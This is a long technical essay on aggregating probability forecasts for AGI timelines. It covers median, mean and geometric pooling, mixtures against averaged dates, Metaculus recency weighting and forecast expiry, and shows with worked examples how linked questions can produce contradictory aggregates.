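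The central step of the proof is short. Let *D* be the rule, let *x* be the list of everyone's probabilities for one outcome, and let *y* be the list for a second outcome. A third outcome takes whatever is left. Coherence requires

*D*(*x*) + *D*(*y*) + *D*(1 − *x* − *y*) = 1

Now imagine that everyone moves their probability for the second outcome to the first. The second outcome has probability zero for everyone, so its aggregate is zero too, and

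*D*(*x* + *y*) + *D*(1 − *x* − *y*) = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *D*(*x* + *y*) = *D*(*x*) + *D*(*y*). A rule that adds up in this way, and whose results always stay between 0 and 1, has to be a weighted sum. (The full proof also shows that *D* must be the same for every event.)

The theorem assumes that the rule covers every event, but real platforms ask only a handful of questions. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* (Dietrich and List, 2017) identifies which sets of questions allow other rules. One such set is nested events, such as "AGI before 2030", "AGI before 2035" and "AGI before 2040", where each event includes the one before it. Coherence requires only that their probabilities never fall as the deadline moves later. The median preserves this ordering, so taking the median at every date gives a valid cumulative curve.

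Problems arise with sets of three or more statements that cannot all be true, although any smaller selection of them can. For example, if the first AGI must be built by a company, a government or someone else, then "not a company", "not a government" and "not someone else" form such a set. Dietrich and List proved that, for large enough sets of questions with that structure, aggregating each question separately again requires a weighted mean. Their proof needs a somewhat stronger condition about agreement. If every forecaster's answers are compatible with one event being certain given another, the aggregate must be compatible with it too.

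The wording of a question can greatly change the median forecast, even when the forecasters, their beliefs and the aggregation rule stay the same. Hana, Ivo and Jun give general AI probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 of arriving before 2030, and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of arriving before 2040. The medians are 0.2 and 0.8, which leaves 0.6 for the years 2030–2039. But if a site asks about those years directly, the three forecasters answer 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the median is 0.2.

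Majority voting can produce an outright contradiction even when every voter is consistent. Suppose a three-person panel votes on whether general AI will arrive before 2035, whether a company will build it, and whether both are true. One member votes yes on all three, another only on the date, and the third only on the company. The majority then accepts the date and the company separately but rejects the two together. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, traces the theory of such cases to Kornhauser and Sager's "doctrinal paradox" in law and Pettit's more general "discursive dilemma", which List and Pettit turned into an impossibility theorem.

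A majority vote is the median of answers that are all 0 or 1, so the two have similar problems. Unlike forecasters, voters can't switch to the mean, because an average of zeros and ones usually falls between 0 and 1, which is neither a yes nor a no. The only weighted average that never does is one that gives a single person all the weight. This is why, as Dietrich and List explain, conditions that lead to averaging for probabilities lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no votes.

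### Looking at all the answers together

The other solution is to handle the questions together. A crude way to do this with medians is to divide each one by their total, so that they sum to 1. Hana, Ivo and Jun's three medians of 0.2 would each become one third.

A more careful repair comes from research on public budgets, where a city combines citizens' proposals for dividing a fixed sum of money. Dividing 100% of probability among outcomes uses the same arithmetic. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) adds imaginary votes, or "phantoms", to every option, one more than the number of real voters. All the phantoms start at zero and move upwards until the medians sum to 1. In one version they stay evenly spaced. For Hana, Ivo and Jun, they stop at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the median of the seven votes on each period is then 1/3. There is always a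 stopping point at which the medians sum to 1, and *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) notes that the resulting division is unique even if the stopping point isn't.

Geometric pooling also has a joint version. It takes the geometric mean of people's probabilities for each complete scenario, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Sums and the chain rule both hold, because every answer comes from the same list of scenarios. But the results depend on how finely someone has divided the scenarios. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, two people both give a 50% chance of no rain, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. If the scenarios are just "rain" and "no rain", the pooled probability of no rain is 50%. If heavy and light rain are separate scenarios, it rises to about 51%.

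A joint method also requires everyone to answer every question, and adding or removing one question can change the aggregates for others. Dietrich and List point out that separate aggregation prevents anyone from manipulating a result this way. Separate aggregation is also far easier to run on a site where people come and go.

### What each rule offers in return

The mean preserves sums but is sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%. Suppose the evidence on a question supports 2%, but three people read it carelessly and say 0.5%, 2% and 8%. The median is 2% and the geometric mean of odds is almost exactly 2%, but the mean is 3.5%, because errors can go much further above 2% than below it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* describes this as a general tendency for random error to push average probabilities towards 50%.

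The mean is also easy to manipulate. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a voter who wants a 60–40 split but asks for 100–0 to move the average closer to 60–40. Many surveys, unlike Metaculus, have no scoring rule to discourage this.

The median avoids both problems, and a few absurd answers barely move it, which is a good reason to prefer it for a single yes-or-no question with a large and uneven crowd. The geometric mean of odds keeps more of the information in a well-founded extreme forecast, and it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated on new evidence before or after pooling. But Elkin and Pettigrew show that no rule with this last property can also pool each event using only the forecasts for that event, preserve agreement among forecasters, and prevent any one forecaster from dictating the result.

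Researchers have long searched for a single best aggregation rule. Genest and Zidek (1986) classified the proposed solutions in *Combining Probability Distributions*, and nearly forty years later Elkin and Pettigrew find that no one strategy suits every purpose.

Each rule in the table is applied to every question separately, with the same coherent forecasters and weights. "Can fail" means that some but not all sets of forecasts produce a contradiction.

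| Relation | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A required milestone is at least as likely as the one that needs it | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Later deadlines never have lower probabilities | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Yes and No sum to 100% | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Three or more exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, sum to 100% | Can fail in either direction, but the total stays below 200% | Holds | Can fail, but the total never exceeds 100% |
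| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Events that everyone considers independent stay independent | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

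## Dates, probabilities and gaps: three summaries that need not agree

For an odd number of equally weighted forecasters, the median of their median dates is the date at which their median probability reaches 50%. So if their answers to a date question and a by-date question about the same event conflict, the cause isn't that one summary takes the median of dates and the other the median of probabilities.

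### Median dates and median probabilities

Let *m*ᵢ be forecaster *i*'s median date, the first date at which their cumulative probability *F*ᵢ reaches 50%. Then *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ 50% exactly when *m*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and the proof takes two lines:

- The median of the *F*ᵢ(*t*) is at least 50% exactly when more than half of the people have *F*ᵢ(*t*) ≥ 50%.
- That happens exactly when more than half of them have *m*ᵢ ≤ *t*, which means that the median of the *m*ᵢ is no later than *t*.

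In an example with five forecasters, Gus's median date for general AI is before 2030, Finn's is between 2030 and 2035, Eva's is the start of 2035, Dan's is the start of 2040, and Cleo's is after 2050. Eva's date is the group's median, and her 50% probability of general AI before 2035 is also the group's median probability.

The proof works for any other percentile. For example, the median of everyone's 10% dates is the date at which the median probability reaches 10%. A site therefore gets the same curve whether it takes medians at each date or at each percentile. Hora, Fransen and colleagues (2013) proposed combining forecasts with this curve in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* and showed that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions. Taylor and Meng (2023) proved in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* that, for an odd number of forecasts,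 medians taken along slanted lines across the graph also give the same curve.

Unequal weights make little difference if each person has the same weight on both questions. "More than half of the people" becomes "more than half of the weight", and the only case that needs care is when the running total of the weights is exactly one half.

That awkward case arises with an even number of people, because the usual median is then the average of the two middle values. Suppose Nora's forecast is a bell curve centred on the start of 2032 with a standard deviation of two years, and Omar's is centred on the start of 2042 with a standard deviation of four years. The midpoint of their median dates is the start of 2037, but the average of their probabilities reaches 50% around May 2035, when Nora's probability is 95% and Omar's is 5%.

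Both answers always lie between the two middle median dates. Nora's and Omar's dates are ten years apart, so the answers can differ a lot. In a crowd of hundreds, the two middle dates will usually be close together. A site can also avoid the problem by always using the earlier of the two middle dates and the higher of the two middle probabilities.

### When the date question uses a mixture

The date question and the by-date question can conflict if the first reports the median of a mixture and the second reports a median probability, as Metaculus probably does. Suppose Pia, Quinn and Rosa give AGI a 95%, 45% and 40% chance of arriving before 2030. The by-date question shows the median, 45%, so AGI before 2030 looks slightly less likely than not. The mixture averages the three probabilities to (95 + 45 + 40)/3 = 60%, so the date question's median falls before 2030. Each person gave the same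 probability on both questions, and two of the three have a median date after 2030.

The conflict can be much larger than 15 percentage points. If 100 people say 99% and 101 people say 2%, the median probability is 2% and the mean is 50.3%. The median date would fall before the deadline if the date question used the mean, while the chance of meeting the deadline would be 2% if the by-date question used the median. Few crowds are that divided, but AGI attracts both people with very short timelines and people who think the idea is confused.

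The mixture can be higher or lower than the median, depending on the deadline. For the five forecasters, the mixture's probability of AGI before 2030 is higher than the median (32.4% against 20%), but its probability of AGI before 2050 is lower (78.8% against 90%). Gus raises the mixture at the early deadline, when most forecasters' probabilities are low, and Cleo lowers it at the late deadline, when most are high. The two curves cross near 2035, where both are close to 50%.

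The same thing happened in a real survey. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, analysed forecasts from 289 machine learning researchers of when machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers and combined the curves in two ways. One was a mixture. For the other, they took the median of the curves' shape parameters and, separately, the median of their scale parameters, then drew the gamma curve with those two values. The mixture was flatter, but the year at which the forecast reached 50% was close to 2060 either way. (Their "median" curve is not the median at each date, so the two-line proof does not cover it.)

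The crowd's answers to a by-date question and a date question may agree quite well when the deadline is near the crowd's median date, but conflict when it is much earlier or later. This matters for early warnings, because people who quote a 10% date are using the part of the curve where a few forecasters have the most influence.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) averaged the cumulative probability curves from 1,714 responses about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In principle, the 2027 figure could arise if a tenth of the respondents were certain that such machines would exist by then and everyone else gave that no chance.

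Some differences between dates and probabilities are already in the answers before anyone aggregates them. Like Katja Grace and colleagues in their earlier survey, Zhang and colleagues asked some respondents for years and others for probabilities. People who gave years had shorter timelines. Zhang and colleagues call them 57% shorter, but that figure is a coefficient of −0.57 in a regression on the logarithm of the timeline, which means about 43% shorter. Using the same aggregation rule for both groups would not remove that difference.

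### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

The median gives the same curve whether a site works with probabilities or dates, but the mean does not. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the two kinds of mean in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* One is the mixture, which averages everyone's probabilities at each date. The other averages everyone's dates at each percentile *q*:

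*t*(*q*) = *w*₁*t*₁(*q*) + *w*₂*t*₂(*q*) + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙ(*q*)

Here *t*ᵢ(*q*) is the date at which forecaster *i*'s cumulative probability reaches *q*. On a graph with dates along the bottom and cumulative probability up the side, the mixture averages the curves vertically and the second method averages them horizontally.

For Nora and Omar, the two methods give very different forecasts:

| | Mean date | Standard deviation | Median date | Before 2030 | 2045 or later |
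|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 2032 | 2 years | 2032 | 15.9% | under 0.1% |
| Omar | 2042 | 4 years | 2042 | 0.1% | 22.7% |
| Averaged probabilities (mixture) | 2037 | 5.9 years | May 2035 | 8.0% | 11.3% |
| Averaged dates | 2037 | 3 years | 2037 | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Lichtendahl and colleagues proved that the mixture and the averaged dates always have the same mean, and that averaging dates always gives the lower variance (the square of the standard deviation). In this example, the probability of AGI before 2030 is eight times as high under the mixture as under the averaged dates.

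The mixture is wider than the averaged-dates forecast unless everyone's curve is the same. Averaging everyone's dates at a randomly chosen percentile gives a random draw from the averaged-dates forecast. Using one randomly chosen person's date at that percentile instead gives a random draw from the mixture. That person's date equals the group average plus an error, and the errors average to zero across people, so they add variance without changing the mean.

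*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) gives the variance of a mixture as the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Nora's and Omar's variances are 4 and 16, which average 10. Their means are each five years from 2037, so the variance of the means is 25. The mixture therefore has a variance of 35 and a standard deviation of 5.9 years. It is wide mostly because Nora and Omar disagree, even though each of them is fairly confident.

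Which average is more accurate seems to depend on the subject. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging at each percentile did better for economists' forecasts of growth and inflation. According to Taylor and Meng, several studies of expert judgement found the mixture noticeably more accurate, and studies of electricity prices disagree. The mixture will be too wide if every individual forecast is well calibrated (for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time), but the extra width helps if individuals are overconfident. Shandross, Howerton and colleagues (2026), in *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*, report that plain mixtures tended to be too wide for short-term epidemic forecasts. For longer-term Covid projections, where the individual models were more overconfident, a mixture that left out extreme values performed best.

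AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can compare the two methods on a long record of AGI dates. For cases without such a record, Howerton and colleagues suggest choosing a method based on why the forecasters disagree. Averaging dates makes sense if they are all making noisy estimates of the same distribution, because their errors should then cancel. The mixture makes sense if they hold rival views of how things will go and one of those views may be right.

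The second description seems to fit AGI better. If Nora thinks today's methods are nearly enough and Omar thinks a breakthrough is missing, a reader's uncertainty should include which of them is right. Averaging their dates produces a confident forecast of 2037, a year both of them consider unlikely.

### Later than the last date, or never

Some forecasters think AGI may never arrive, and others may expect it after the last date a question offers. On a Metaculus date question with an open upper bound, forecasters can put probability beyond the last date, and the question can resolve there. For example, a question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as later than its upper bound of 29 March 2022.

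A median can include answers of "never" by counting them as later than every date. A person who gives "never" a probability above 50% has a median of "never". Suppose Sam's median date is 2035, Tess's is 2070 and Uma's is "never". The median of the three is 2070. If a survey team leaves Uma out because she has no date to report, the median drops to the middle of 2052, although nobody has changed their mind.

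A mixture and a median can also conflict. If Sam, Tess and Uma give AGI a 90%, 55% and 2% chance of arriving before 2100, the median is 55% and the mean is 49%. The median answer to a by-date question would make AGI this century more likely than not, while the mixture of answers to a date question ending in 2100 would have a median of "after 2100". This reverses the conflict over 2030, where the date question was more optimistic.

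Averaging dates has more serious problems. If someone's curve levels off at 80%, it never reaches 90%, so that person has no 90% date to average. If a curve is flat in the middle, many dates share the same percentile. Taylor and Meng therefore assume strictly rising curves when they discuss averaging dates.

Surveys don't always give people a way to say "never". In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), some experts explained in a comment box that their extreme answers meant the scenario would not happen or was impossible. If three people answer 10, 40 and 1,000 years, and the third means "never", the median is 40 years but the mean is 350. Fitting a gamma curve hides the problem, because a gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is, strictly speaking, wrong for respondents who doubt that human-level AI will ever exist, and warn readers to remember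 this when looking at the far end of the curve.

The mean date is therefore a poor headline figure for an AGI question, because it depends on what number stands in for "never". Means can be useful for other questions. The blog post *Metaculus and medians* criticized Metaculus for showing a median of about 248,000 monkeypox infections in 2022, when the mean of the same distribution, about 1.7 million, was a better guide to the expected harm. When a commenter said a mean would be silly for the weak AGI question, the post's author agreed that the median matters more for arrival dates.

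### Why median gaps do not follow from median dates

Unfortunately, means subtract and medians don't. Suppose three people each give a single number of months from now until weak AGI and until general AI:

| | Weak AGI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vik | 12 | 60 | 48 |
| Wanda | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Yusuf | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Median | 36 | 60 | 12 |
| Mean | 36 | 60 | 24 |

The median dates are 24 months apart, but the median gap is 12 months. The median date for weak AGI is Wanda's and the median date for general AI is Vik's, so subtracting one from the other mixes two people's forecasts. No forecaster in the table expects a gap of 24 months.

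The median gap can also be larger than the difference between the median dates. If the three people kept their weak AGI dates but expected general AI in 48, 40 and 96 months, their gaps would be 36, 4 and 36 months. The median gap would be 36 months, but the median dates would be only 12 months apart. So readers can't infer the cause of a mismatch from its direction.

If the same coherent people answer all three questions with the same weights, and all of them expect both events to happen eventually, the difference between the mean dates always equals the mean gap. This holds for mixtures as well as single dates. It may not hold for the means of curves built from medians, because combining by medians does not preserve the mean, as Taylor and Meng note.

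On Metaculus, the medians of the date questions imply a delay of 57 months, while the gap question's median is 26 months. A reader who could compare means might conclude that the gap question implies the longer delay, because its mean was at one point at least 98 months.

### The same problem inside one person's forecast

A single coherent forecaster's median for the gap between two events can also differ from the gap between their median dates, as the three-scenario table near the beginning showed. Long tails make this likely even without contrived scenarios.

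Suppose Zoe thinks that weak AGI has the same chance of arriving in each coming month, if it hasn't arrived already, and that the average wait is 36 months. She expects a second wait of the same kind between weak AGI and general AI, also averaging 36 months and independent of the first. The chance that one such wait lasts longer than *x* months is *e*^(−*x*/36), so its median is 36 × ln 2, or 25.0 months. The chance that both waits together last longer than *x* months is

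(1 + *x*/36) × *e*^(−*x*/36)

which falls to 50% at about 60.4 months. Zoe's median dates are therefore 35.4 months apart, while her median gap is 25.0 months.

The distribution of a single wait is very lopsided, so its median is only 69% of its 36-month mean. The sum of two waits is less lopsided, because a long first wait is often followed by a short second one, so its median is 84% of its 72-month mean. The difference between the median dates is therefore larger than the median gap.

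If everyone on Metaculus held exactly Zoe's beliefs, combining their forecasts by median or by mixture would reproduce her figures: 25 months to weak AGI, 60 months to general AI and a gap of 25 months. The mismatch would appear even though the forecasters all agreed, the pools did not differ and everyone's beliefs were coherent.

### How far apart the figures can be

For people who give single dates, there is a limit. Let *a* be the smallest gap that anyone in the pool expects and *b* the largest. If forecaster *i* expects weak AGI at *x*ᵢ and general AI at *y*ᵢ, then for every person

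*x*ᵢ + *a* ≤ *y*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ + *b*

Medians preserve order, and adding the same number to every date moves the median by that number. So

median of *x* + *a* ≤ median of *y* ≤ median of *x* + *b*

The difference between the median dates therefore lies between *a* and *b*. In the table with Vik, Wanda and Yusuf, the median dates differ by 24 months, and the individual gaps range from 12 to 48 months. The proof also works for an even number of people and for weighted medians, if the same people answer both questions with the same weights.

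If each forecaster gave a single date for each event, the 57-month difference on Metaculus would require at least one of them to expect a gap of 57 months or more. That condition is easily met, because some forecasters on the gap question clearly took gaps of more than 50 years seriously. The limit would be informative if nobody expected a gap of more than, say, 48 months, because a 57-month difference would then mean that the pools or weights differed, or that some people's answers were inconsistent.

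When people give full distributions, the median gap can differ from the gap between the median dates. In the crowd that shares Zoe's beliefs, everyone's median gap is 25.0 months, but the median dates are 35.4 months apart. If a site takes the median of people's median dates, the limit holds when *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest differences between any one person's two median dates. If it mixes people's distributions, *a* and *b* must be the shortest and longest gaps to which anyone gives some probability. This second limit excludes very little, because a forecaster with a long tail gives some probability to gaps of many decades.

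Counting how many people expect a long gap gives a more useful limit. Suppose an odd number of people give single dates, and at most 10% expect a gap of more than 12 months. If at least 60% expect weak AGI by a certain date, then at least 50% must expect general AI no later than 12 months after that date, and so the median date for general AI can't be later than that either. One person who expects a 50-year gap therefore has little effect on the median dates in a large crowd, unless the dates near the middle are far apart.

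## Recency weighting and forecasts that have gone stale

If every forecaster is coherent and has the same weight on every question, the aggregate can never rate a milestone as less likely than another milestone that requires it. On Metaculus the weights usually differ, because a person's weight on a question depends on how recently they forecast compared with everyone else on that question. Someone who updated the weak AGI question this morning and last touched the general AI question in 2022 has a lot of weight on the first and almost none on the second.

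### How much the newest forecasts count

Metaculus numbers people's latest forecasts from the oldest (*n* = 1) to the newest (*n* = *N*) and gives each one the weight

*w*(*n*) ∝ *e*^√*n*

The formula dates from 2021 or earlier, and Metaculus' *FAQ* still described the same procedure in late 2026. The procedure's stated aim is to respond to big changes in opinion while staying fairly insensitive to outliers.

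With 100 forecasters, the newest has a weight of *e*^10, or about 22,000, and the oldest has a weight of *e*, or about 2.7. To find anyone's share, you need the total. The oldest *M* weights add up to almost exactly

(2√*M* − 1.5) × *e*^√*M*

which is the area under the curve *e*^√*x* plus half of the last weight. The oldest 87 of 100 forecasters therefore hold

(2√87 − 1.5)/(2√100 − 1.5) × *e*^(√87 − √100) = 0.927 × 0.510 = 47.3%

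of the weight, which leaves 52.7% for the newest 13. (The newest 12 would hold 49.8%, just short of half.) The same calculation for 1,700 forecasters, roughly the size of the two main AGI questions in 2025, gives the newest 56 a share of 50.4%. So 13% of the smaller crowd can outvote the rest, but in the larger crowd it takes only 3.3%.

The effective number of forecasters, meaning the number of equally weighted people whose average would be as noisy as the weighted one, puts this in a single figure. If people's errors are independent and equally large, with variance σ², the average of *k* equally weighted forecasts has variance σ²/*k*. A weighted average has variance σ² × (sum of *w*²)/(sum of *w*)². Setting the two equal gives

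effective number = (sum of *w*)² / (sum of *w*²)

The arithmetic is easier if the newest forecast counts as 1 and the others as fractions of it:

| | 100 forecasters | 1,700 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 18.50 | 80.96 |
| Sum of squared weights | 10.01 | 41.23 |
| Effective number | 34 | 159 |
| Newest forecaster's share | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Share of the older half | 3.7% | 0.0004% |

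The effective number of equally weighted forecasters is approximately 4√*N* − 6, where *N* is the number of people forecasting. Quadrupling *N* only roughly doubles the effective number, so a question with few forecasters is at less of a disadvantage than you would expect from *N* alone. The 357 people on Metaculus' gap question count as about 70 equally weighted forecasters, and the 1,900 on the general AI question as about 168.

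The last row of the table is the most surprising. On a question with 1,700 forecasters, the 850 with the oldest forecasts could all switch to "never" without visibly moving the aggregate, if their new forecasts kept the old ones' places in the recency order.

Recency weighting depends on the order in which forecasts were made, not on their dates, as *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* points out. If you are the newest of 100 forecasters, you have 5.4% of the weight. If 30 of the others update tomorrow, their forecasts will be newer than yours and your share will fall to about 1.1%. If nobody else forecasts for two years, you will keep the 5.4%, however much has happened in AI since.

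### Dates in the wrong order

Suppose 100 people answer both the weak AGI question and the general AI question, each with a single date. All of them are coherent and expect weak AGI first. Thirteen of them, who have much longer timelines than the rest, were the last to update their forecasts on the weak AGI question and the first to answer the general AI question.

| | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
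| 87 people | 2028 | 2031 |
| 13 people | 2036 | 2050 |
| Median with equal weights | 2028 | 2031 |
| Median with recency weights | 2036 | 2031 |

On the weak AGI question, the 13 hold 52.7% of the weight, so the weighted median is their date. On the general AI question, they hold about 0.05%, so the weighted median is the date the other 87 gave. The site would then show general AI arriving five years before weak AGI.

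A mixture gives the same two dates here, since less than half of the weight on the weak AGI question is on 2028. If the 13 spread their probability over several years, the mixture's median would fall somewhat before 2036, because roughly the earliest 5% of their probability would be enough to bring the total to 50%.

A small change in weight can move the aggregate by years. If one of the 13 has the oldest forecast on the weak AGI question and the other twelve have the newest, together they hold 49.8% of the weight, and the site shows 2028. If she then reaffirms her forecast, which records it again with today's date, the group's share rises to 52.7% and the aggregate moves to 2036, although nobody has changed their mind.

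When questions are in one group, reaffirming renews all of a person's standing forecasts in the group at once, which helps keep that person's weights similar across the questions. The weak and general AI questions are on separate pages, so people must renew each forecast separately.

This example is contrived, because the same minority updated most recently on one page and least recently on the other, which would rarely happen in practice. Suppose instead that 1,700 people answer the same by-date question on two pages, each giving the same probability on both, and that the order in which they update one page is unrelated to the order on the other. If the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between the two weighted means has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. With equal weights, the difference would be exactly zero.

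For the general AI question in 2026, the quartiles suggest that 3.2 points near the median correspond to four to nine months. That is enough to make two aggregates look slightly inconsistent, but it is far less than the 31 months between the 57-month and 26-month figures. Recency weighting could produce a gap that large only if people who updated recently differed from everyone else, and by different amounts on different questions. This could happen if, for example, a piece of news prompted one camp to update its forecasts on one of the questions.

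### Forecasts that people forget to update

In the example with 87 and 13 people, every standing forecast matched what its owner believed. Forecasts can also contradict each other because some are out of date. Suppose Ada expects weak AGI in 2034 and general AI in 2038, and enters both dates. Some news then convinces her that each will come seven years earlier, in 2027 and 2031. She updates her general AI forecast but forgets to update the one for weak AGI. Her standing forecasts now put weak AGI in 2034 and general AI in 2031, a combination she has never believed. Her old and new beliefs are each coherent, but the site now has one date from each.

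Equal weights would not fix the contradiction in Ada's own forecasts, but they might keep it out of the aggregate. Suppose 100 people start with Ada's original dates, and 13 of them, including Ada, update their general AI forecasts after the news but forget to update their weak AGI forecasts. With equal weights, the median for general AI stays at 2038, after the weak AGI median of 2034. With recency weights, the 13 new forecasts move the general AI median to 2031 while the weak AGI median stays at 2034, so the aggregate wrongly puts general AI before weak AGI.

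If those 13 had updated both questions, the site would have shown 2027 and 2031, a coherent view that reflected the news without waiting for the other 87 to return. Recency weighting therefore works well against stale forecasts when people update linked questions together, but it can make things worse when they don't.

Recency weighting also can't help much with a question that everyone neglects, because the newest forecast gets the largest weight even if it is three years old. The Metaculus gap question might be an example. Between the 2025 and 2026 figures, the two AGI dates moved about 30 months closer together, while the gap forecast fell by less than five months. We would expect this if people kept updating their forecasts on the date questions but not on the gap question, or if the gap forecasters had expected a short gap all along and saw no reason to change. We can't tell which happened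 from the aggregates.

### How long a forecast stays on the books

Metaculus also guards against stale forecasts by making them expire. By default, a forecast expires once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed since the forecaster last made or reaffirmed it. Metaculus sends a reminder email beforehand, and forecasters can change the percentage in their account settings. An expired forecast still counts in earlier aggregates, but the forecaster stops earning score on the question until they return, which gives them a reason to do so.

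Ten percent of a question's lifetime can be about five weeks or almost 18 years. RyanBeck's *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed* (2024) was open for just over a year. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) is due to stay open for about fifty years. Anthony's weak AGI question and Metaculus' general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* (2020), close almost 180 years after they opened.

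| Question | Opened | Closing date | A forecast expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a lab claim AGI in 2025? | 20 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 | 38 days |
| Who will develop the first AGI? | 7 August 2025 | 31 December 2075 | 5 years |
| General AI question | 23 August 2020 | 24 December 2199 | 17.9 years |
| Weak AGI question | 18 January 2020 | 1 January 2200 | 18.0 years |

Under the default limit, a forecast made the day the general AI question opened would expire in mid-2038, more than seven years after the question's 2026 median of November 2030. No forecast on either of the two main AGI questions is old enough yet for the default to have removed it. Unless people withdraw their old forecasts or choose a shorter limit, only recency weighting reduces the influence of those forecasts.

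Automatic withdrawal keeps forecasts on short questions recent, but the uneven limits can also leave linked questions with different forecaster pools, even if exactly the same people answered both at first. Someone who answered both the one-year question and the general AI question on 1 January 2025, and then never came back, dropped out of the first in early February 2025, but their forecast on the second could stand until late 2042.

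A limit in months or years would suit AGI questions better than a percentage of the time until a closing date in 2199, which nobody meant as a forecast of when the question would be settled. The crowd would shrink, because many people would ignore the reminder. With recency weights the loss would be modest, since dropping the older half of 1,700 forecasts would remove 0.0004% of the weight.

### Are recent forecasts better?

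Given all this trouble, why not count everyone equally? The main reason is accuracy. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared ways of combining forecasts on 899 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had already resolved, and ran each method with and without recency weights. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Rule | Recency weights | Equal weights |
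|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.138 |

Recency weights improved every rule by 0.013 to 0.016. The best and worst weighted rules are 0.006 apart, so weighting mattered more than the choice between a median and a mean. Sevilla adapted a script by Simon M, whose comparison on about 850 questions had produced the same six scores to three decimal places. The two comparisons used largely the same questions and the same method, so their agreement helps confirm the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence.

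The comparison probably overstates how well recency weighting would work for AGI questions. The script takes one stored set of forecasts per question, apparently the last before the question closed. By then the news has often nearly settled the answer, and anyone who hasn't updated for months is obviously wrong. AGI questions are far from that stage. People who update often may also be better forecasters, in which case part of the gain comes from giving more weight to skilled forecasters rather than to fresh forecasts.

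Recency weighting did less well in a test at earlier points in a question's life. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2025) scored aggregate forecasts on 650 Metaculus questions, open for 145 days on average, at an early, a middle and a late stage. A median of the most recent 20% of forecasts had the same Brier score as the unweighted median, 0.143, and did worse on measures that compared the two question by question. A median with exponentially decaying weights had a worse Brier score, 0.151.

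Metaculus uses neither of these rules. The exponential weights shrink by 10% with each older forecast, so the newest seven always hold more than half the weight and the effective number of forecasts never exceeds 19. For the 893 forecasts on a typical question in this test, Metaculus' formula would give an effective number of about 114. The data also included every forecast a person had made on a question, not just their latest. The result does show that discounting older forecasts too steeply loses more information than it gains.

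Hassoun and colleagues proposed a method that discounts old forecasts only when opinion seems to have shifted. It works like this:

1. For every point in the sequence of forecasts, compare the forecasts before it with those after it. The method sorts them into five bins (0–20%, 20–40% and so on) and calculates how likely the counts would be if opinion had changed at that point.
2. Combine this with a starting assumption that there is a one in ten chance of a real change between any forecast and the next. The result is a probability, for each point, that the most recent change happened there.
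3. Weight each forecast by the probability that its owner made it after the most recent change, and take the weighted median.

Suppose there are 100 forecasts, and the method gives a 70% chance that the last change came just after the 60th, a 20% chance that it came just after the 90th, and a 10% chance that it came before all of them. The oldest 60 forecasts then get a weight of 0.1 each, the next 30 get 0.8, and the newest 10 get 1. The newest 10 therefore get a quarter of the total weight. Under Metaculus' formula they would get 43%, whether or not there had been a change.

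On a real question about whether Donald Trump would be president in 2019, forecasts rose during a burst of activity in early August 2017. As of that October, the method gave weights between 0.8 and 1 to forecasts made after the shift, and less than 0.25 to earlier ones. Across the 650 questions, its median had a Brier score of 0.137, and it was the only method in the test to beat the unweighted median on all four question-by-question measures. The improvement was small, around 4% to 6% of the distance to a perfect score. The method also did better in a preliminary test on questions with numerical answers, but by a smaller margin.

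The method is attractive for AGI forecasts because opinion tends to jump after a new model or a surprising result, and between jumps an old forecast may be as good as a new one. But the method still sets the weights for each question separately. If some news shifted opinion on the general AI question but not on the weak AGI question, the method would discount old forecasts only on the first, so the same person could again have very different weights on the two.

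## Different and unequal groups of forecasters

Two linked questions can contradict each other even if every forecast is up to date and every forecaster has the same weight, because different people may answer them. Suppose a site has 100 forecasters. All of them are coherent, and each gives a single date for each event:

| | Weak AGI | General AI | Number answering the weak AGI question | Number answering the general AI question |
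|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people with short timelines | 2028 | 2031 | 30 | 60 |
| 40 people with long timelines | 2036 | 2050 | 40 | 20 |

If everyone answered both questions, the median would be 2028 for weak AGI and 2031 for general AI. But people with long timelines make up 40 of the 70 who answer the weak AGI question and only 20 of the 80 who answer the general AI question, so the medians are 2036 and 2031. The site shows general AI arriving five years before weak AGI, although all 100 people expect weak AGI first.

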